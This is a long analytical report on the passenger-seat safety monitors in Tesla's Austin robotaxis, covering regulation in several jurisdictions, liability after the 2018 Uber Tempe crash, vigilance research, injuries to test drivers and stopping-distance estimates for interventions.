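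Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver to have an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. To get it, a company must declare that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and must supply a plan for emergency crews. Most of this relies on the company's own statements. However, the state can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public, whereas it previously had no way to take a fleet off the road.

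The state did not require the authorisation until 28 May 2026, almost nine months after the law took effect. This weakens Electrek's suggestion that Tesla moved its operators behind the wheel for motorway trips on 1 September 2025 to avoid needing authorisation under the law.

The new law does not define a role for a person in the passenger seat. Someone who cannot steer or brake is hard to describe as a human driver, so the natural reading is that a car with only a monitor aboard needs the same authorisation as an empty one.

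TechSpot nonetheless states that Texas regulations require a human safety monitor to remain inside the car, but it cites no statute. The 2017 law suggests otherwise, as does what companies have done under it. Waymo tested in Austin for six months without a safety driver, and Tesla began public rides with no employee in the car in January 2026. The Drive (2026) found that Tesla staff were following those robotaxis in chase cars, but staff in another vehicle would not satisfy a rule requiring a monitor inside the car.

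Using a monitor was almost certainly Tesla's own choice. Texas could in theory have required one of Tesla alone and later lifted the requirement, but nothing in TechSpot's article suggests that it did. The monitor is therefore better evidence of Tesla's view of its software than a legally required one would have been, because a company fully confident in its cars could have left the seat empty from the start.

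### California's two kinds of permit

In its 2018 testing rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a test driver as a person who sits in the driver's seat, holds the right licence and can take over active physical control at any time. A passenger-seat monitor doesn't meet this definition, regardless of training, because they aren't in the driver's seat and can't take over active physical control.

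A car with only a monitor falls under the DMV's separate permit for driverless testing. To get it, the manufacturer must certify that the car meets Level 4 or 5 and can operate without a driver inside. It must also keep a communication link to the car, with a remote operator to monitor it, and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. Cruise's December 2020 tests ran under this type of permit even though an employee with a kill switch sat in the front.

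The utilities commission also requires its own permits for carrying the public. Its programmes come in "drivered" and "driverless" versions, each of which builds on the matching DMV permit. A ride with a monitor but no driver would again count as driverless, and a stop button would not make the monitor a driver unless the regulators rewrote their definitions. The commission opened a new rulemaking on these programmes in August 2025, the one in which Tesla and Waymo argued over names, so the details may change.

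Under such rules, a company needs the same permit to test with an employee in the passenger seat as with no employee in the car, even though the employee makes the test safer. Without that permit, it can carry passengers only with the employee at the wheel. Tesla did this in the Bay Area. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, told investors in July 2025 that Tesla would put someone behind the wheel at first, "just to expedite while we wait for regulatory approval" (Fortune, 2025).

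Under Tesla's terms of service, riders in California would travel with a safety driver using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while rides elsewhere were "conducted autonomously", according to Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025). In April 2025, Tesla had told the commission that the system in its California tests was Level 2. Mathews could not establish whether this label described the technology or was just the safest answer to give a regulator. Richard Bishop, a consultant on automated vehicles, told her that companies speak as conservatively as possible in such filings, so the label might reveal little about what the cars could do.

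### Britain and China

Under the British government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, a trial needs a driver or safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". The code is guidance, not a statute, but ignoring it could be used against a company in court.

A monitor who can only order a stop may be ready and willing to resume control, but is not able to in any ordinary sense, because the car's own system carries out the stop and keeps steering until it ends. A British trial with a Tesla-style monitor would probably need another person who could take control, perhaps a remote driver. The remote driver would be the safety operator in the code's sense, and the employee in the car would be an additional precaution. The code's test is stricter than California's in one respect, because it depends on what the person can do and not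 just where the person sits.

Chinese authorities have come closest to giving the passenger seat its own legal status. In Beijing, companies needed new permission each time they moved the supervisor to another seat, so they had to qualify for the stage in which the supervisor could stop the car but not drive it. Tesla made the equivalent decisions itself in Austin and could quickly reverse them.

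National guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 set staffing by the level of automation. Taxis with conditional or high automation, roughly SAE Levels 3 and 4, must carry an employee. Fully automated taxis may rely on remote safety officers if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three cars. An operator that wants to remove the employee from a Level 4 taxi therefore needs a higher classification and the city's consent, however confident it is in the software.

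An officer responsible for three moving cars cannot watch each one as closely as a monitor watches a single car, so the staffing rule assumes that the cars will mostly alert the officer when they need help. As the first section explained, a system does not send an alert about an error it has failed to detect. Replacing a monitor in each car with one control-room officer for every three cars therefore removes most of the protection against such errors, however good the officer's controls are.

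### The emergency handle

People who think a car still drives itself when an employee has to sit in it and watch can compare the monitor to a train passenger beside an emergency handle. Pulling the handle stops the train, but it doesn't make the passenger the driver or mean that the railway only partly trained its driver. Tesla also promises riders that they can always ask the car to pull over or stop. Its privacy notice mentions an in-vehicle "Emergency Stop" that a rider can use, though this may be the pull-over button under another name. On this view, if being able to request a stop made the monitor a driver, it would also make riders in the back seat drivers.

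This argument is right about the button, and SAE International accepts it in its example of a passenger with an emergency lever. It fits the person's job much less well. A train passenger can read or sleep for the whole journey without making the railway less safe, whereas the company pays the monitor to watch the road and uses a camera to check that they do.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, asks whether Tesla expects its remote staff to monitor the car continuously. Someone who waits for the car to ask for help has a support job, while someone who must notice trouble unprompted is part of what keeps the car safe. Applied to the passenger seat, Koopman's question suggests asking what Tesla would do if the monitor fell asleep halfway through a trip. If Tesla would be content to let the ride continue, the handle comparison holds, but if it would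 end the ride, it is counting on the monitor's attention.

Tesla has argued that its Bay Area cars are not "autonomous vehicles" under California law. It quoted the state's vehicle code, which excludes systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", and emphasized those words. Under this standard, monitoring is enough, even if the human has no steering wheel. If the Austin cars could not drive safely without the monitor watching, they would not be "autonomous vehicles" either, by Tesla's reasoning.

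Elias Martinez, who runs a public tracker of the software's performance, told Fortune (2025) that the service was nowhere near safe enough to remove its monitors. He pointed to a near-accident in which a car drove towards an oncoming train. One incident is not enough to tell how often the monitors were needed, but it makes it hard to argue that they were there only for appearance.

Tesla can reasonably reply that the code's definition depends on what the system is capable of, and that the presence of a monitor does not prove the system incapable. A company may need to keep a monitor in the car for a while to find out that the precaution is unnecessary. The monitor's presence alone therefore does not establish whether the Austin cars were autonomous under California's definition. That would require knowing how often the monitors stepped in and what would have happened if they had not, and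 Tesla has not released those figures.

The two sides disagree partly because "Level 4" describes the car's design, while "supervised" describes how Tesla ran the service. Both terms applied to the Austin cars when a monitor was aboard. The handle comparison is a fair defence of the design label, but a bad argument for treating a monitored trip as if nobody had been watching. If such a trip ends without a crash, an outsider cannot work out how much the software and the monitor each contributed.

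### Responsibility after a crash

Rafaela Vasquez, the defendant in the best-known criminal case against a safety operator, had access to all the car's controls. She was the safety driver of an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A year later the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the matter from the local prosecutor, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

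A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Prosecutors accused her of watching a television programme on her phone instead of the road. In July 2023, before the case reached trial, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

That outcome is a limited guide because a plea settles one person's case and sets no precedent on how to divide blame between a safety driver and a company. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, had named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators. Only Vasquez faced charges, which may reassure companies that employ safety operators but not the operators themselves.

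Prosecutors would have a harder time at almost every step with a monitor who has no brake. Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and could have braked or steered, so it was straightforward to argue that she was in charge of the car. A monitor in Austin is not the operator under Texas traffic law, so prosecutors would have to base their case on the monitor's failure to watch and press a button.

Under the Texas penal code, a failure to act is an offence only if a law makes it one or imposes a duty to act. Drivers have many such duties, but no traffic rule requires the person in the front passenger seat to watch the road. A monitor's duty to keep watching comes mainly from an employment contract and the company's training, and a defence lawyer would argue that these do not create a duty imposed by law.

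The prosecution would also have to show that the monitor's failure to order a stop caused the death. If a pedestrian had been straight ahead, it could try to prove that an attentive monitor would have had time to see her, find the button and press it, and that the car would then have stopped or slowed enough to save her life. Evidence of how the car responds to the button would come largely from Tesla. If the car had instead swerved into the path of a lorry, stopping in the lane might not have prevented the death, and even a monitor who had been asleep could truthfully say so.

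A distracted monitor is no less careless than Vasquez, since both would have neglected the same task. But legal blame usually depends on what a person could have prevented, so a company that takes away the monitor's brake also reduces the monitor's exposure to blame.

Much of the responsibility ought to pass to the company, which chose the seat and the controls. Texas partly does this by treating the system's owner as the operator, but only for traffic law, so it does not settle who pays for an injury or whether anyone committed a crime. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations are more explicit. They place liability on the driver when an automated vehicle with a driver is at fault, and on the owner or manager when the vehicle is fully automated and has no driver. Someone would still have to decide whether an employee with a stop button counts as a driver.

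An injured person who sues would probably not need to establish the monitor's status, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and Tesla also built the car and wrote the software. Contract terms may limit what riders can recover. Tesla's terms for its Level 2 rides cap liability at the fare or $100, whichever is greater, to the extent the law allows. A pedestrian has not accepted those terms and could sue over the software, the monitor's inattention and the decision to put the monitor in a seat without a brake.

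## Watching the road and noticing a fault

Watching for the moment to press the stop button is harder than pressing it, because the monitor must stay alert for the whole shift and almost nothing happens during most of it. People are poor at staying alert for rare events, and these events become rarer as the car's driving improves.

Suppose a robotaxi averages 15 mph in city traffic and makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. A monitor working eight-hour days would see one about every eight working days. If engineers then made these mistakes ten times rarer, the car would be much safer, but the monitor would go about four months between them and could get used to seeing nothing go wrong.

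### Why attention fades

The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that attention declines over time in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they were already missing more of the double steps after the first half hour.

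People are also more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The task was otherwise the same, so the increase was mainly due to the targets' rarity.

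Research on driving points to the same conclusion, though neither experiment involved a road and a street is more interesting to watch than a blank dial. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that long periods of passive monitoring reduce vigilance, slow takeovers and raise the risk of a crash when the automation fails. Researchers call drivers "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what is going on and have to work it out again before acting.

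An alarm can alert an inattentive driver, but no alarm sounds for an error the system has not detected. The driver must then notice the hazard, notice that the car is not reacting, and decide that it will not.

### Takeovers on request and faults without a warning

Much of the research on takeovers studies the easier case, in which the car alerts the driver to take over. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 57 drivers in a simulator with a wheel and pedals. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. Seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead, the car beeped three times and displayed a message, and the driver had to take over and change lanes.

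Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, especially in their first reflexive actions. How well they then drove depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands.

These results transfer poorly to safety monitors. The request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session, so the drivers had no time to get bored, and they knew it was coming. The researchers also discarded 16 takeovers in which the driver either acted before the request or forgot to press a button. That was reasonable in a study of requests, but a monitor's job is to act without waiting for one.

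A 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues tested a task closer to that job. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the lane. The automation did not react or give a warning. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the object although they were looking at it.

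The researchers had told the drivers to supervise, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. The drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to handle it, and they realized too late that it wouldn't. This failure is more worrying than looking away because the person's posture doesn't reveal it. A safety monitor can also look straight at a hazard and react too late because they trust the car to respond.

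The kind of hazard also affects how drivers handle the car. Azimi and colleagues compared how drivers in a simulator responded to a pedestrian and to a stationary crash while they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, and the secondary tasks had smaller effects on handling. A pedestrian may stop, turn back or speed up, so the driver has to keep revising the plan.

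A monitor performs no manoeuvre and only has to decide whether to order a stop, so the response might be quicker than a driver's. It might also be slower, because a driver can brake lightly while deciding, whereas a monitor has to choose between a full stop and nothing. None of these experiments put the watcher in the passenger seat, so using their reaction times to calculate a monitor's stopping distance involves some guesswork.

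### The Tempe crash

Rafaela Vasquez, whose prosecution the previous section described, was supervising an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, when it killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018. Investigators have reconstructed, almost second by second, how Vasquez failed to watch the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

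The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the automated driving system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
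| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the system classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registered an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
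| 1.5 | Classed her as unknown and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; could no longer steer around her; began a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Steered left |
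| 0 | Car hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds afterwards |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software mishandled the detections. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. As a result, it treated a person who had crossed most of the road as a series of new objects, several of them apparently stationary.

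Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, Uber allowed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

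All this left the driver as the main protection in an emergency, and she was not watching the road. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data showed no interaction with it for the last 19 minutes. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

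Earlier in the trip, the same driver had handled a requested takeover well. The system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and she took manual control three seconds later. She missed the later emergency, for which the system gave almost no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

A quick look at the operator's record would not have identified her as a problem. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience.

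Uber had also removed two protections. Its cars had carried a second operator until the company installed the tablet and left one person to do everything. The tablet made logging events simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator still increased the demands on the remaining driver. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber did not replace either function.

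Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system working, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, even though the automatic brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but they suggest that even a late response would have helped a great deal.

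The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that a person could see considerably more than the camera had recorded.

The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the habit of checking a machine less because it usually works. It blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The car had a camera pointing at the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings.

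Arizona's transport department also drew criticism. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's committee to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice, and the authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain, before testing, how they would deal with inattentive operators.

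The operator was certainly careless to watch television at work, but Uber shared the blame for the crash. It could have discovered her behaviour from its own camera, and it had built a car whose emergency plan depended on her attention. The NTSB was right to treat her behaviour as something an employer should expect and plan for, although one driver's recordings cannot show how common it was.

### What the passenger seat changes

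A monitor in the front passenger seat would have had much the same view of Herzberg as a driver. She came from the left, the side farther from the monitor, but 3.9 seconds before impact the car was still about 243 feet away. At that distance, a person a few feet to one side is nearly straight ahead. With the driver's seat empty, no driver would have blocked the monitor's view.

The seat matters more for hazards close to the car. In an American car the monitor sits on the right, so the empty driver's seat, the door and the roof pillars hide the car's left side. A cyclist coming up on that side may be out of sight until level with the bonnet. The monitor sees the right-hand kerb better than a driver would, which is useful when the car is dropping someone off.

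The mirrors do not make up for this, because the interior mirror and the left door mirror normally face the driver's seat and show the wrong part of the scene from the passenger seat. The company could turn them towards the monitor if the software doesn't need a human to use them, but anyone who later had to take the driver's seat would need to reset them. A monitor can also turn round and look, but that means taking their eyes off the road ahead.

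This blind area matters because test cars are often hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. A safety driver who sees a van approaching in the mirror can let the car roll forward a little, but a monitor probably won't see the van and has no control that would help.

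The monitor also cannot feel the steering wheel move. Uber required its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. A driver in that position can feel the wheel start to turn before the car has moved far, and an unexpected turn is often the first sign that the software has misjudged something. The monitor has to be looking at the wheel to notice it turn, and can feel a mistake only when the car begins to move the wrong way.

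A picture of the car's planned path on the centre screen could warn the monitor earlier, but each glance at it takes their eyes off the road. The picture also comes from the same software that the monitor is supposed to be checking. If the software has missed a cyclist, the screen will show a clear road, and a monitor who trusts it may be falsely reassured.

### What safety drivers say about the work

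Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 Chinese safety drivers from eight companies between March and July 2022 for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). All of them had worked with cars at SAE Levels 3 or 4 and had driving controls, so they were not monitors in the sense used here. Most had driven for a living before, often for ride-hailing services.

Their answers seem to contradict the laboratory findings. Twenty-four of the 26 said supervising took much more attention than driving. Few thought their attention declined over time, and some said it improved. One said he became tenser the longer he drove, and another was exhausted by the end of the day.

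Several things could reconcile this with the experiments. The drivers took regular breaks and usually drove for no more than an hour at a stretch. They supervised imperfect software on busy urban roads, and it may have made mistakes often enough to keep them alert. Unlike volunteers in a simulator, they could also be hurt. But people are bad at noticing their own lapses, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may not have wanted to admit to any. So although the interviews are good evidence that the work is tiring, they only weakly support the idea that people can keep doing it without missing things.

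The drivers learned where their cars failed mainly through experience. One reported the same fault at the same intersection several times without getting it fixed. Knowing the trouble spots makes watching easier because a driver can concentrate on them, but this knowledge goes out of date. Each software update could change how the car behaved, and engineers often gave only a rough idea of what was new. One driver nearly hit an obstacle while testing a repair that an engineer had told him was complete.

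Companies also disagreed about when a driver should step in. Some told drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. Others wanted them to wait, because an early takeover spoils the data by hiding what the car would have done. One driver admitted that when the road was empty he occasionally let odd behaviour continue out of curiosity. But in an emergency, the drivers said they ignored the company's preferences and grabbed the wheel, and 21 of them said they would do so even if the car might be right.

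A monitor told to wait is in a worse position than these drivers, who can still try to swerve if they wait too long. By then, a monitor's stop command has lost most of its effect. A company that wants its monitors to collect data on unusual behaviour should at least tell them plainly that stopping early will never count against them.

The risk of being blamed added to the drivers' strain. When the automated system broke a traffic law, the Chinese drivers received the penalty points on their own licences. Eight said they could be punished or dismissed for an accident, and two-thirds of the drivers thought their companies assigned responsibility unfairly. One pointed out that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for causing it, but a driver who does nothing has failed at the job.

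### Injuries from the cars themselves

Safety operators can get hurt without a collision. Sudden braking or swerving injured at least 24 Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, according to Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The figure comes from federal workplace-safety records that TechCrunch obtained and published in August 2026. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, also attributes the injuries to hard braking.

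The injuries were mostly sprains, back pain and whiplash, but a few were serious. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked for children in its path. Another heard a crack when the car reversed unexpectedly and the fast-turning steering wheel caught his hand. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota SUVs were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for objects that were not there, and that sometimes the whole system shut down and stopped the car abruptly.

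Estrada (2026) reports in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. Some of Waymo's injuries happened in its depots, not on the street. Without the hours or miles behind them, the figures don't show whether the work became more dangerous or there was just more of it. The count may also be low, since employees don't always report injuries such as a sore neck.

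These figures are for test drivers, so they apply only partly to a monitor. Someone in the passenger seat cannot catch a hand in the steering wheel, but is still exposed to hard braking and has no accelerator to override a stop for an object that is not there. In the case of the children, the car may well have been right to stop, but a stop that saves a pedestrian can still injure the people inside.

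The figures don't cover Tesla. Richman mentions a former Tesla employee who called the company's robotaxi testing in Texas "dangerous" and complained of poor oversight, collisions and software that was not ready. These are one person's allegations, and they don't show how often Tesla's monitors were hurt.

### Keeping operators attentive

Limiting how long an operator watches the road has the best general support, since Mackworth and many later researchers found that performance drops with time. The hour-long stints in China fit that evidence, although half-hour stints would fit it better. Time limits do little when an operator isn't trying to watch. They would not have helped in Tempe, where the driver had been on duty for about 45 minutes, was not tired, and had taken her longest look away from the road on the first lap.

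Sleep is a different problem from boredom, and it has caused at least one crash. The Information reported that a Waymo driver, alone in a minivan on a California motorway in June 2018, apparently dozed off and touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated system. The van hit the central barrier. A monitor who falls asleep in the passenger seat cannot touch the accelerator, but the car will carry on with nobody watching, and the riders may not realise.

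In 2022, Waymo published a framework for preventing, monitoring and responding to fatigue among its test drivers. This is more than most companies have made public. The framework describes a programme but does not test whether the programme reduces crashes.

A cabin camera can detect both sleep and distraction, provided that a person or an automatic system acts on the footage. Uber had a camera in its car in Tempe but seldom reviewed the recordings. The driver looked down so often and for so long that an automatic alert would very probably have sounded long before the crash. After the crash, Uber began monitoring its operators' attention live, which the NTSB welcomed. Tesla has not published how often its cabin-camera checks find an inattentive operator.

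Victor's experiment shows the limit of this remedy. A camera measures where a driver is looking, and 21 of his drivers were looking at the object they hit. To address this, a company has to change what operators expect, perhaps by letting them experience convincing failures on a closed track. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans so that screeners find something now and then, but a robotaxi company could hardly stage a near-collision with paying riders on board.

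A second operator divides the work and makes it harder for either person to watch television unnoticed. Uber brought the second operator back after the crash, and the NTSB approved. The argument for two operators is sensible, but it is based on a single accident rather than a comparison of crews. Two people can also chat, or each assume that the other is watching the road. A second employee would take a rider's seat in a Model Y and leave no room for a rider in a two-seat Cybercab.

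Some driving instructors have their pupils say aloud what they see and what they expect to happen. A monitor who did this would find it hard to drift off, and a colleague or a microphone could detect any silence. But speaking takes some attention away from the road. Angela Young and colleagues found in 2014 that people who gave a running commentary responded more slowly to hazards on film. Commentary may work better as a training exercise than as a routine for the whole shift, and few riders would enjoy hearing an employee list possible hazards.

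## Stopping the car from the passenger seat

A monitor who notices a hazard in time still has to get the car to brake. A driver would press the pedal, but the monitor has to touch a button on the centre screen and wait for the car's computer to register the touch and apply the brakes. At 30 mph, the car travels 13.4 metres, nearly three times its own length, for every second this takes.

### From hazard to standstill

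The stop command suits a situation where the robotaxi's software has missed a broken-down car in the lane ahead, because stopping is the right response.

| Stage | What happens | What is known about the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The broken-down car comes into view | Depends on the road |
| Recognition | The monitor sees it and notices that the robotaxi is not slowing | Experiments have measured this for drivers; any figure for a monitor is an assumption |
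| Decision | The monitor judges whether the robotaxi will still react by itself | Assumed; there is one rough count from a video |
| Button | A finger reaches the right spot on the screen | Assumed |
| System response | The computer registers the touch and calls for braking | Tesla has not published it |
| Braking | The robotaxi slows down | Depends on how hard it brakes, which Tesla has not published |
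| Standstill | The robotaxi stays put until someone gets it moving | About a minute in some filmed cases |

In a June 2025 video, a UPS truck backs towards a robotaxi and the safety monitor presses a button on the car's screen. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Robotaxi Crime Stopped by Driver*, a blog post hostile to Tesla, counts about five seconds between the monitor's first move towards the screen and pressing the button. That figure is rough because it comes from counting aloud against the video, and the monitor was probably not slow. According to Electrek's *Whoopsie! Uh oh! Here’s all of Tesla Robotaxi’s goofs and gaffes*, the monitor held a finger over the button and pressed it when the car seemed unlikely to stop on its own.

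If that reading is right, most of the five seconds went on the decision, during which a driver could already have been braking lightly.

### Stopping from 30 mph

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes come on and the distance it covers while braking:

distance = speed × (reaction time + system delay) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Deceleration is the speed the car loses each second. On a dry road, 7 metres per second per second (m/s²) is hard braking, and 4 m/s² is firm but milder. These and the other inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of a Tesla robotaxi or its monitors.

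A safety driver in a car moving at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) takes 1.0 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The pedal adds almost no system delay. The car covers 13.4 metres before braking and 12.8 metres while braking, so it stops in about 26 metres.

When a monitor sees the same hazard at the same moment, the touchscreen and computer add half a second, so the car covers 20.1 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes as hard as the driver's car, it is still doing about 22 mph at the point where the driver's car stopped, and it stops after 33 metres in total. If Stop in Lane brakes at only 4 m/s², the car passes that point at about 26 mph and stops after about 43 metres.

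A car hitting something at 22 mph has about half the energy it had at 30 mph, so the monitor has made the crash much less severe, but a driver would have avoided it.

The result depends heavily on the extra delay, as the same formula shows for other values:

| Monitor's extra delay | Speed at the driver's stopping point, braking at 7 m/s² | The same, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 mph | 20 mph |
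| 0.2 s | 14 mph | 22 mph |
| 0.5 s | 22 mph | 26 mph |
| 1.0 s | 30 mph | 30 mph |

If the extra delay is a full second, the car's brakes have not yet come on when it reaches the point where a driver would have stopped it. Even with no extra delay, a car that brakes gently instead of hard is still moving at 20 mph at that point. Tesla would have to provide both the delay and the braking rate for anyone to work out how much protection a monitor gives at city speeds.

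The half second may be too pessimistic. A monitor whose finger is already on the button has less far to move than a driver whose foot is resting on the floor, and a good computer can respond to a touch in much less than half a second. But the calculation leaves out the driver's ability to swerve and assumes that both people recognise the hazard equally fast, although a monitor cannot feel the wheel and may be slower.

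Tesla could measure the system's part of the delay in an afternoon by pressing the button at 30 mph on a closed track and recording where the car stops, and it may well have done so. Before the launch, it answered NHTSA's questions about the programme but reportedly asked the agency to keep the answers confidential (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*).

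### Stopping at walking pace

Delay adds much less to the stopping distance at very low speed. An extra half second adds 0.9 metres at 4 mph (1.8 m/s), compared with 6.7 metres at 30 mph.

A robotaxi creeping towards a parked truck at 4 mph, with 30 centimetres left, will touch it in about a sixth of a second, too soon for anyone who has only just noticed the danger to prevent contact. Under the same assumptions as before, a safety driver has to notice the danger with about 2.0 metres to go and a monitor with 2.9 metres, or 3.1 metres if the car brakes at 4 m/s². The car covers nearly all of that distance during the reaction time and delay.

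If the monitor presses the button early enough for the brakes to come on 30 centimetres from the truck, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops with about 7 centimetres to spare. At 4 m/s², it needs 40 centimetres to stop, so it bumps the truck at about 2 mph, which might dent a panel.

Low speed also helps the monitor because the hazard is usually in plain view for several seconds. If the hazard is a parked truck, stopping the robotaxi is enough to avoid a collision, though someone may have to move it afterwards.

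One of the first interventions in Austin was of this kind. A YouTuber who posts as Dirty Tesla had just got out of his robotaxi and was filming it leave a car park when it nearly hit a parked car. The monitor stopped it, then apparently changed seats and drove it away, although Electrek notes that the video does not show that part. The footage is first-hand evidence of the near miss and the stop, but it does not include the distance or speed needed to check the stop against the formula.

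### The reversing delivery truck

The UPS incident also happened at low speed, but the other vehicle was moving. Dave Lee, the investor taking the ride, published the footage in a 39-minute video comparing a Tesla robotaxi, a Waymo and an Uber, at about the 29-minute mark. Carrier Management (2025) describes the same sequence, in which the truck started to back up and the monitor hit a button to stop the car.

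The robotaxi stopped halfway into the parking space, according to Aregay in *First Safety-Critical Tesla Robotaxi Intervention Captured on Video*, and stayed there while the UPS driver kept reversing. Many viewers commented that a human driver would have backed out and given up the space. The truck had just enough room to finish, but the monitor had no way to make more, so avoiding contact was up to the UPS driver.

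Some of Tesla's supporters blamed the UPS driver, and one thought the robotaxi would have stopped by itself but admitted it might have touched the truck. Lee's video is good evidence that the monitor pressed the button and that the car then stopped, but only Tesla's recordings could show what the software was about to do. Electrek credits monitors with avoiding two accidents in the first three days, though it would be safer to call them possible accidents.

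The record of those first days is unusually complete because almost every rider was an invited enthusiast with a camera. The service had about ten cars and some twenty riders, who filmed or livestreamed nearly all of the miles. Later interventions with ordinary passengers were much less likely to reach YouTube, so a drop in the number of videos would not mean that monitors were stepping in less often.

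### Railway crossings

The best-known intervention of the following month came at a railway crossing. Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, posted on 14 July 2025, after a 42-minute ride, that the robotaxi had not detected an approaching train and "the safety observer had to stop the vehicle until the train had passed". *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes the post and describes the event as nearly deadly.

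Tegtmeyer took it far more calmly. He called the ride almost perfect, and Aregay reports in *A Tesla Robotaxi Passenger Says a Tesla Employee Had to Intervene* that he gave it an "A". He was in the car and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in a service he admired, so his account is good evidence that the monitor stopped the car for a train. It does not establish how close the car came to the tracks or how much time the monitor had to spare.

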